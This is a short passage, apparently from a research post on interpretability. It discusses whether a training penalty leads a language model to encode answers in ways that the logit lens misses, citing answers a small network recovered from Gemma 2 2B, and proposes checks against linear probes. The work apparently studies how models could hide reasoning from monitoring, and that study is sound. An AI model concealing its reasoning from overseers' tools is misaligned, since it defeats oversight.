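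A code produced by a penalty may not resemble anything that ordinary training produces, so the same comparison should also include features from unmodified models. The answers that Billa's small neural network recovered from Gemma 2 2B, but that the logit lens could not find, are candidates if ordinary linear probes miss them too, which should be checked first.
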